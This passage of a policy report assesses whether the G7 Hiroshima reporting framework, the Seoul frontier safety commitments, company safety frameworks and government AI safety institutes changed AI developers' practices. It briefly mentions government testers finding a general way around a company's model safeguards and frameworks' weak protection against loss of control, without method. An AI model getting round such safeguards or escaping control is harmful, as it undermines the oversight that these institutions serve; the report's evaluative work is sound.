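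Seven American companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already promised much of this in July 2023, when they made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and the labelling of AI content. For them the code was probably shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, meaning that it required little they would not have done without it.

In March 2024 G7 ministers asked for a way to monitor how companies applied the code. The OECD wrote a questionnaire, tested it with 20 organisations in ten countries, and opened it in February 2025. It had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects from risk assessment to research spending. Companies answer in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers in full.

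OECD staff check that an organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They do not assess whether the answers are true. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list for giving inaccurate information or acting against its own report, but it does not look for such cases, so an outsider would have to discover them.

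### Who reported and who stayed away

By the end of April 2025, 19 organisations had reported. The number reached 25 by the end of the year, and another 35 reports had appeared by late November 2026, according to the OECD's public table.

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, to late November |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
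| Other countries | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

The first cycle included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, along with large Japanese companies such as NEC, NTT and Fujitsu. It also included a preparatory school in South Korea and three organisations with fewer than ten employees. The scheme is meant for "advanced AI systems", but its description of these closely resembles the OECD's broad definition of AI in general, so almost any organisation that works with AI can take part.

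France accounts for the whole increase in 2026. It held the G7 presidency that year, and the OECD launched a new version of the questionnaire in Paris. Japan, which started the process, had supplied the most reports in 2025. This suggests that host governments can persuade local companies to report. That is an effect of the forum, but on disclosure rather than on how companies build AI.

Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral have never reported. Meta and Mistral had helped to shape the questionnaire, according to *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025). Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba could not take part, because China is outside the groups of countries whose organisations are eligible. The scheme therefore misses several of the companies whose behaviour matters most, even though 66 countries and regions had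 joined a group of governments supporting the Hiroshima process by March 2026.

The scheme also has trouble keeping its participants. Reports are due every year, but only about 16 of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had done so again by late November 2026. Amazon and SoftBank were among those that had not. OECD (2026), which announced the new version, listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it, including Amazon and Mistral. About 20 of these had a report in the table by late November, even though publishing a report is probably the easiest part of the process. The others may still be preparing one, since the OECD accepts reports at any time and will use those it receives by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

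### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD released version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. It is simpler to fill in, especially for small companies, and it separates organisations that develop models from those that build applications or only use AI, so each can focus on the relevant questions. It also includes questions about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains that several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, which lets readers count how many organisations claim a given practice.

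Early results show why this helps. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* covers 31 reports from June to September 2026 and finds that 26 of the organisations build or use agents. Twenty of the 26 described specific ways of identifying the risks. The other six did not, a gap that open-ended answers could easily have hidden. Eight assessed the whole system around an agent, including the tools and data it can reach.

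These figures cover a single point in time and come from organisations that chose to report. They cannot be compared with the 2025 answers because the first version had no equivalent tick-boxes. From 2027 the OECD will be able to follow the same organisations over time, if enough of them keep reporting. Version 2.0 added no check on whether the answers are accurate.

### Two readings of the first cycle

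The most thorough outside assessment is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), a joint study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American research organisations. The researchers read the 24 reports published by late November 2025, received 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed, used or studied the scheme. Unlike earlier researchers, they also asked organisations that had not reported. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the answers may not represent the wider AI community. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one contributor to the study had joined Amazon's cloud business by the time it appeared.

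Research on the G7 code found that filling in its reporting questionnaire helped organisations clarify who was responsible for what, find gaps and bring existing policies together. Publishing the answers could also improve an organisation's reputation and give business customers information about their supplier.

Readers had a harder time comparing the reports, which ran from nine to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide policies, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on a single model. A customer who wanted to compare how two developers test for dangerous capabilities might find a general policy in one report and a link in the other. Ema and colleagues found that some participants strongly objected to a sample ranking of the reports. The objection is partly fair, since a crude score could penalise honest companies, but companies with weak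 practices also have reason to dislike comparison.

Bogen and colleagues also found most answers too general to verify. Companies described "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but rarely gave error rates or other results. Most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. Some of the companies under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than others and pointed to documents they had published elsewhere. The answers lacked detail partly because many questions covered only whether an organisation did something, not how.

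The OECD judged much the same material more positively. Its press release on the first 20 reports (OECD (2025)) said that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a post about the same analysis, called the scheme a "quiet but significant revolution" and said that transparency was becoming the norm.

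The two accounts differ in tone but agree on several points. In its post, the OECD also acknowledges that the reports are sometimes hard to compare, that few companies had technical tools for marking AI-generated content, and that participants wanted clearer questions. The accounts differ over how much the reports can prove. Reports from twenty volunteers cannot show that transparency is the industry norm, and a single round cannot show that practice is improving, because there is no earlier round to compare it with. The claim that companies are "taking significant steps" also relies on their own descriptions, which the OECD had not checked. The OECD designed and runs the scheme, so it has a reason to present it as a success.

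### Whether any company changed its practice because of the code

Bogen and colleagues asked organisations that had reported whether completing the questionnaire had encouraged changes to internal policy. Their survey form, published as an appendix, offered "yes", "maybe" and "no" as options, but their article does not give the totals. They recommend that future reports explain how a company's processes have changed and whether the scheme was the reason, which suggests that the first reports seldom did so.

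Companies' public comments mostly concern paperwork and coordination. Tokyo College's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* (2026) describes a University of Tokyo event in November 2025 at which eight participating companies each spoke for about a minute. The speaker from ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, said difficult questions had made him notice aspects of AI governance he had overlooked. Rakuten found it could adapt many of its existing rules for IT systems to AI. Fujitsu brought its research, ethics, quality and security departments together to write the report. At KDDI, a telecoms company, the coordinator could use ChatGPT to produce first drafts because the answers mainly reorganised information the company had already made public.

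ABEJA's comment comes closest to a change in practice, because a company has to notice a gap before it can close it. But according to Tokyo College's account, none of the eight named a safety test, release decision or safeguard that their company had adopted because of the code. This would have been a good occasion to give such an example, since the organisers wanted to show other companies why they should join. However, one minute is short, and an internal change may be hard to describe without revealing confidential details.

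Reports from two leading developers also suggest that the code had little effect. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers most questions by referring readers to the company's existing Transparency Hub, often to a section on its voluntary commitments, and does not credit any practice to the code. It also cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework first published in September 2023, a month before the code. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is much more detailed. Its answers on identifying risks describe the company's own safety framework, outside testers and agreements with the American and British AI safety institutes, but do not name the code as a reason for any of them. The questionnaire had no question about reasons, so this omission is only moderate evidence against an effect.

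The code may have had more influence on the Japanese government. *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, contains a section on the Hiroshima guiding principles, which the G7 issued together with the code. The guidelines are voluntary, like the code, but they bring the G7's text to many Japanese companies that would never fill in the questionnaire. NEC's representative said at the Tokyo event that the company had joined partly because it expected Japanese policy to follow the Hiroshima process. Companies that expect this have a reason to prepare early, even though the code is not binding.

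For companies that sell in Europe, EU law is the main rival explanation for any improvement. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) noted that companies in the first cycle emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports a comparison by CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, which found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 concern matters that the EU AI Act or its code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers. The match was strong or partial for 58% of those, or about 46% of all the questions. Companies can therefore use some of the same evidence for both. But if a company improves its testing and then reports the improvement to the OECD, the prospect of EU fines is a more likely cause than a questionnaire whose answers nobody verifies.

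The remaining 20% of the questions offer a better test of the code's effect. If companies that report every year improved on the practices those questions cover, while similar companies that do not take part, such as Meta, did not, EU law would be a poor explanation and the G7's code a more plausible one. Researchers would need to check the improvements independently, because the reports alone cannot show whether a company changed its practices or only its descriptions of them.

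## The AI Seoul Summit and company safety frameworks

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how a company will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable AI models. Because the promise had a deadline and called for a public document, outsiders can check compliance more easily than they can with the G7's code for AI developers. Twelve of the twenty companies that eventually signed have published a framework, most of them close to the deadline. It is harder to tell whether the frameworks changed how companies build and release models, and several companies have since weakened theirs.

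### The summits and the Seoul promise

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, mainly to discuss severe risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Britain and South Korea hosted the second in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, France the third in Paris in February 2025, and India the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Brookings (2026) saw the New Delhi meeting as shifting the agenda from safety towards the spread and use of AI. According to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), 89 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including the United States, which had not endorsed the Paris one.

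AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the companies' pledge in a database of AI policies, contains three promises that outsiders can compare with what happened later. Each company would:

- set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them;
- publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025; and
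- in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

A threshold usually describes something dangerous that a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, quotes an example from OpenAI. A model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk.

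The pledge also gave companies considerable discretion. Their approaches "may evolve", provided they explain the changes publicly. They can withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the text names nobody to check whether they comply.

### Who published a framework

Four more companies joined after the summit, and the British government added them to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), three days before the deadline. The table is based mainly on METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

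| Company | Joined the pledge | First published a framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | December 2023 |
| Google | May 2024 | May 2024, four days before the summit |
| Naver | May 2024 | 2024, after the summit |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft | May 2024 | February 2025 |
| xAI | May 2024 | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) |
| Magic | After the summit | Mid-2024 |
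| Nvidia | After the summit | Early 2025 |
| Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | May 2024 | None by June 2026 |
| Inflection, Technology Innovation Institute | May 2024 | None by December 2025 |
| IBM, Samsung | May 2024 | Only related documents by December 2025 |
| 01.AI, MiniMax | After the summit | None by December 2025 |

IBM summarised its existing AI policies without addressing severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The later dates for Mistral and Zhipu come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index graded nine AI companies using evidence collected until 3 June 2026, and recommended that Mistral and Zhipu each publish a full framework.

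Some of the eight may think the promise does not apply to them, because the pledge covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Inflection, for instance, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the summit. But it signed, and its co-founder Reid Hoffman looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in France, in the UK government's press release announcing the pledge, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

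### How much the summit contributed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published their frameworks before the summit. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. OpenAI's Anna Makanju said in the press release that the pledge would promote wider use of practices like the framework her company had "adopted last year". For these companies the pledge was alignment in Pawlak and Rupp's sense, since it described what they already did. Google's case is less clear, because it published its framework shortly before the summit and may have been preparing for it.

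None of the other thirteen original signatories had a framework in May 2024, but seven of them (54%) had published one by March 2025. The timing is the best evidence that the pledge mattered. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with frameworks in September 2024, and METR listed twelve by the following March. METR's list then did not change until at least December. If companies had mainly been responding to better models or growing public concern, more of them would probably have published after the deadline too. EU duties for developers of the largest models did not apply until August 2025, so they do not explain the many frameworks published in February.

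Comparing signatories with other companies is harder, because most leading developers signed. One possible comparison is among the sixteen companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Six of them never joined the Seoul pledge: Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. None of these six appears on METR's list of published frameworks, while eight of the ten that joined the pledge do. The gap exaggerates the effect of signing, since most of the six do not compete to build the most capable models and had less reason to write a framework.

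Chinese developers allow a closer comparison, and among them signing made no visible difference. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. Neither had Alibaba or DeepSeek, which did not sign. DeepSeek was among several Chinese companies that made similar promises under a separate Chinese scheme, so the idea of safety commitments may have spread further than published frameworks did. Magic, by contrast, published a framework before it joined the pledge.

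The summit's possible effect on publication is therefore limited to eight companies: the seven original signatories that published after it, and Nvidia. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI would probably have needed to publish a framework within a year anyway because of new laws in Europe and California, so the summit may only have made them publish sooner. Naver, Cohere and G42 faced less outside pressure and are the most likely to have published nothing without it. This is still a larger effect than can be shown for most of the forums covered so far, but it is a change in companies' written rules, and a company could publish a framework that required very little of it.

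### What the frameworks commit companies to

By METR's count in December 2025, only six of the twelve published frameworks contained all three main elements of the pledge: capability thresholds, conditions for halting a release, and conditions for halting development. These were the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Cohere's had none of these elements. So six of the twenty signatories had published what they promised in Seoul, even when the mere presence of each element is enough to count.

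In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". One or two researchers gave the first scores, and others checked them for consistency.

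The median score was 18%. A framework that copied the best passage on every criterion from the other companies would have scored 54%, so the low scores are not simply the result of an impossible standard. The weakest areas included:

- looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, where nine of the twelve scored zero and the rest no more than 10%;
- stating how much risk the company would accept, where every company scored below 25%; and
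- protecting against loss of control, meaning an AI system that people can no longer direct or stop, where the median was 6%.

The second weakness is that many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them, although under the Seoul pledge it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Several also measure risk against what competitors have already released. Under Meta's framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely" enable a threat, so an equally dangerous model from a rival could keep Meta's model below the threshold.

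The Future of Life Institute published newer ratings in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded each company from A to F on several subjects, including safety frameworks.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues' score | Future of Life Institute's grade for frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
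| Amazon, Microsoft | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded |
| Alibaba, Z.ai | No framework | D− |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | No framework | F |

The two ratings agree on the leaders and on xAI's low position among the large American developers. Comparing them cannot show a trend, because their methods differ. For example, the Future of Life Institute gave Alibaba and Z.ai some credit for the Chinese rules they operate under, although neither company had a framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason to treat G42's third place with some caution.

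Both sets of ratings measure documents more than conduct. Stelling and colleagues assessed only the texts, so a company with good unpublished procedures could score badly and one that ignores its own framework could score well. They note that companies outside the leading group wrote the best passage on 16 of the 65 criteria. One possible reason is that a company can make promises more easily if it doesn't expect to build a model dangerous enough to test them.

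### When companies had to act on their promises

Many companies failed the first test of the pledge, which was to publish a safety framework on time. Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, reported that most of the original signatories had not fulfilled every part of the pledge. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) reproduces the group's statement, which named Mistral, Meta and xAI. Meta had published a framework by then and xAI a draft, so the group was judging what the frameworks contained as well as whether they were on time.

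xAI provides the clearest case of a company departing from its own text. Stelling and colleagues report that it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's tests and limits, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. The draft framework had also set specific thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them. The final version, published in August, left those thresholds out. It also dropped a commitment to let outside testers probe the company's safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" in many places.

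Google DeepMind also loosened its framework in 2025. An earlier version defined one threshold for AI research partly as doubling the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress, while the new version refers to "substantially accelerating" historical rates. The new version also removes the names of the internal councils that review risks, and it lets the company consider competitors' models when deciding whether an increase in risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for some of the changes at the two companies, and they note that outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company has learned something or merely relaxed its standards. They acknowledge that internal practice may not have changed.

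Anthropic made the most consequential revision. Its original framework committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a British research institute. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

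Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Giving up the promise to pause conflicts with the Seoul commitment not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot contain. But the Seoul pledge also lets companies change their approaches if they explain why, and Anthropic published its reasoning at length. By the requirement to explain changes, the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind were clearer breaches, though they attracted less criticism.

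By mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own. This outcome fits Downs and colleagues' argument about deep agreements. A company gives up little by promising to stop while its models are far from the threshold, but it gives up a great deal by keeping that promise once they are close and its rivals carry on. The Seoul pledge gave companies no assurance that the others would stop too. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify.

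Companies have nevertheless held some models back. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser. In June 2026 it released a successor with added safeguards, Fable 5, to the public. The signatories promised this kind of conduct, but it is weak evidence that the summit changed Anthropic's behavior. The company's framework was older than the pledge, and releasing a tool for mass hacking would have exposed it to lawsuits and government action whatever it had signed. The US Commerce Department did order Fable 5 suspended on national security grounds within days of its release.

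### How the White House commitments compare

The White House commitments are a useful comparison because companies made them to a single government, with no deadline for showing what they had done. Eight more companies joined the original seven in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test and secure their models and to report publicly on the models' limits.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. A company scored a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. Companies scored worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained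 model and that a thief would need to copy it. They averaged 17% on this measure, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with Stelling and colleagues' lower ones, because the White House study measured whether a company had disclosed any adequate evidence of an action, while SaferAI judged how detailed and firm a promise was. A company could also have scored low in the White House study because it did the work without describing it, which is plausible for security measures. Some commitments suited only certain companies. For example, a business that mostly uses other developers' models has few weights of its own to protect.

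Model weight security offers a small before-and-after test of the Seoul pledge. Meta, Cohere and Nvidia were among the companies with no evidence of weight security at the end of 2024. All three published frameworks within about three months, and METR found measures for protecting model weights in each. The summit's deadline probably prompted this disclosure, since the White House commitments had covered the subject for more than a year without producing it. It is unknown whether the companies added new protections or only described existing ones.

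Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they did only because of it. Neither the White House nor the hosts in Seoul asked for this. The Seoul pledge did require companies to publish a framework, which was an improvement because it gave critics something specific to hold them to.

### How frameworks became legal duties

Governments have since made frameworks compulsory for some developers. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, including violations of a developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would count as one. New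 York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to assess and reduce those risks. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, under which they give the EU's AI Office a framework with measurable levels of risk. Because the framework goes to the regulator, a company such as Mistral could have one that the public has never seen.

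These laws resemble the Seoul pledge, but their origins partly predate it. California senator Scott Wiener introduced an earlier bill requiring safety protocols in February 2024, three months before the summit. The governor vetoed it, and Senate Bill 53 was Wiener's second attempt. EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act on 21 May 2024, the same day the companies signed in Seoul, so the pledge cannot have influenced the Act's main duties. It could have influenced the later American laws and the code of practice, which experts drafted over the following year.

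GovAI describes companies' frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules. This is plausible because legislators who wanted to regulate thresholds and safeguards could point to documents that leading developers had already written, and it was harder for those companies to call the requirement unworkable. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have supplied such examples without the summit. Seoul added more examples and a text in which companies from several continents accepted the idea. To show that the Seoul pledge affected the laws, a researcher would need drafting records or testimony in which legislators relied on it rather than on the companies' earlier frameworks.

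The laws also make it harder to measure the pledge's continuing influence. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks that five leading developers published in 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect. Improvements made after that point are more likely to reflect the law than the 2024 pledge.

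Legal force may also have a drawback, because if a state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, the developer has a reason to promise less. Existing laws reduce this danger by requiring frameworks to cover certain subjects, but they let companies decide many of the details. The Future of Life Institute found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision.

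### The company commitments made in New Delhi

The New Delhi summit produced new company pledges, but on other subjects. On 19 February 2026, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the participants, along with four Indian developers. All seven foreign companies had signed the Seoul pledge and published frameworks.

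The participants made two voluntary promises. One was to share anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI, which could inform government policy on jobs and other matters. The other, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026), was to test models in more languages and cultural settings. Fortune (2026) called them "safety commitments". Testing in more languages could reveal safeguards that work in English but fail in Hindi. However, neither promise covers thresholds for severe risk or when a company should stop.

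The promise on usage data probably required little new work from some of the largest participants, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already published studies of how people use their models. The language promise could require more, especially from companies that test mainly in English. Researchers could measure its effect by recording which languages each company's model cards covered before February 2026 and checking whether participants added languages faster than xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers, which are not on The Asia Group's list.

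## AI summits, government safety institutes and the UN Dialogue on AI

Governments also made promises at the AI summits, and some set up new public bodies. Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, which test and study advanced AI models, around the Bletchley summit of November 2023. At least six other governments had followed by the Paris summit in February 2025. The summits also produced an international scientific report on AI risks and a series of joint declarations. In 2026 the United Nations added a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI governance, which is open to all 193 member states.

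### How the safety institutes spread

| Country | Institute announced | Connection with a summit |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | October 2023 | A week before Bletchley, as successor to an existing taskforce |
| United States | November 2023 | In London, on the first day of the Bletchley summit |
| Japan | December 2023 | The month after Bletchley |
| Canada | April 2024 | The month before Seoul |
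| South Korea | May 2024 | At the Seoul summit |
| India | January 2025 | Less than two weeks before Paris |

These dates are limited evidence of the summits' influence, because a government that already plans an institute has good reason to delay the announcement until a summit. Britain had set up its taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million, two months before it announced that it would host a summit. In the United States, President Biden had already directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in an executive order of 30 October 2023, to write guidelines for testing AI. Both countries would probably have had some kind of testing body without Bletchley.

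The name is better evidence. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an "AI Safety Institute" in late October, the United States used the same name within a week, and Japan, Canada, South Korea, Singapore and India adopted it later. Governments responding to ChatGPT independently would be unlikely to all choose that name. This looks like emulation in Simmons and colleagues' sense, and the summits, where ministers met and compared plans, are the obvious channel. But a name is easy to copy. Singapore gave it to an existing research centre, for example, and India's institute is mainly a network of universities and other partners.

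Budgets varied widely. Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million for 2024, and Canada promised 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. Neither the British nor the American institute can require a company to hand over a model or stop it from releasing one. The EU's AI Office can demand information from developers and evaluate their models, but those powers come from the EU AI Act, which did not result from the summits.

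Both original institutes have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. Three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or free speech. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI still tests models for cyber and biological risks, but it also assesses foreign AI systems and opposes foreign rules it considers burdensome for American companies.

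The institutes have survived a change of government in both countries, helped by staff and budgets that most summit promises lack. However, both governments kept the part of the work that served their own national security, which they had reason to do regardless of what they had said at Bletchley.

### Whether companies let governments test models before release

On the second day at Bletchley, a group of governments and leading AI companies agreed that governments should have a role in testing the next generation of models before and after release. China attended the summit but did not join this agreement. The text set no deadline and did not define what access meant, so a company could give governments a few days with a finished product and say it had complied.

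Politico reported in April 2024 that, of the leading developers, only Google DeepMind had given the British institute anything close to pre-release access. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute. The British and American testers then examined OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them.

In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements on pre-release testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). With these agreements, at least five major American developers had voluntarily accepted government testing, two and a half years after Bletchley.

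The tests have changed some products. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said that it had redesigned part of its safeguards because government testers had found a general way around them. Private testers might have found the same flaws, and fixing a flaw is a much smaller step than cancelling a launch. Even so, few other forums covered so far helped to create a body that a company credits for an engineering decision.

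It is harder to tell how much of this resulted from the Bletchley summit. The summit probably led more governments to set up institutes, and to do so sooner. But the companies also wanted help from people with access to classified knowledge about weapons, and they had reason to cooperate with officials who might otherwise regulate them.

The newest American arrangement seems to come more from security concerns than from the summits. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a classified process to identify the most capable models and a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing or approval. As Tanner and colleagues point out, it does not directly mention testing, and the only purpose it gives for the 30 days is to decide whether a model is among the most capable. The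 Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cyber security agency are in charge, while NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consultative role. It isn't clear whether CAISI will get to test the models that companies submit. The United States may therefore get earlier access to more models while making less use of the institute it announced at Bletchley.

### The network's joint tests

At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU said they would connect their institutes, and the resulting network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. For its first joint exercise, British, American and Singaporean testers ran the same kinds of tests on Llama 3.1, which Meta had released four months earlier. They found that small differences in method could change the results. Two more exercises followed in 2025, one comparing safety tests in ten languages and the other looking at AI agents.

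These exercises were meant to improve the tests. A model that is already public works well for this, but testing it cannot affect the decision to release it. The work is useful because it helps give governments a common way to measure, and governments that measure differently will argue about numbers before they can argue about risk. The network would have a clearer effect if institutes began to accept each other's results, so that a developer tested in London did not have to repeat the test in Tokyo.

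In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name more accurately describes its work and drops the word "safety", which the British and American bodies had already removed from their own names.

In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, experts generally agreed that independent evaluation was needed beyond the government institutes. They also complained that outsiders know little about how leading developers reduce risks internally, apart from what the companies publish.

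### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a review of the science on advanced AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit and the first full edition before Paris. The second edition, announced in February 2026, involved over 100 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations (PR Newswire, 2026). Britain's institute provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

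This report would almost certainly not exist without the summit. Whether it has influenced policy is a separate question, and the evidence comes mostly from the experts' discussion in July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary, three things point to some influence:

- California's rules on reporting AI incidents, part of the state's Senate Bill 53, draw on the international report and on a study by the state's own experts.
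- Chinese AI law includes the report's division of risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risk, and Chinese work on tracking risks now follows it.
- Different forums have begun to discuss the same set of risks, partly because of the major scientific reports.

The Chinese example would be the strongest evidence of influence, because China's government has little reason to please the British secretariat. Details like a borrowed classification also helped to trace the OECD's definition of AI. But the summary names neither the speakers nor the laws, and Chinese drafters could easily have thought of "misuse" and "malfunction" as categories themselves. In California, the first version of the bill came before even the interim report, so the report may have affected what companies must disclose under the law but did not start the legislation.

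### What the governments declared

The Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed it. It committed them to cooperate on understanding these risks and to keep meeting, which they have done.

States made their most specific promise at Seoul, where ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on defining when the risks of a frontier model become severe, and to take the proposals further at the Paris summit. The Paris statement contained no such thresholds. Companies had accepted a similar task at Seoul with the same deadline, and most of those that signed at least published something. No watchdog tracked what the governments published, and few people noticed that their thresholds were missing.

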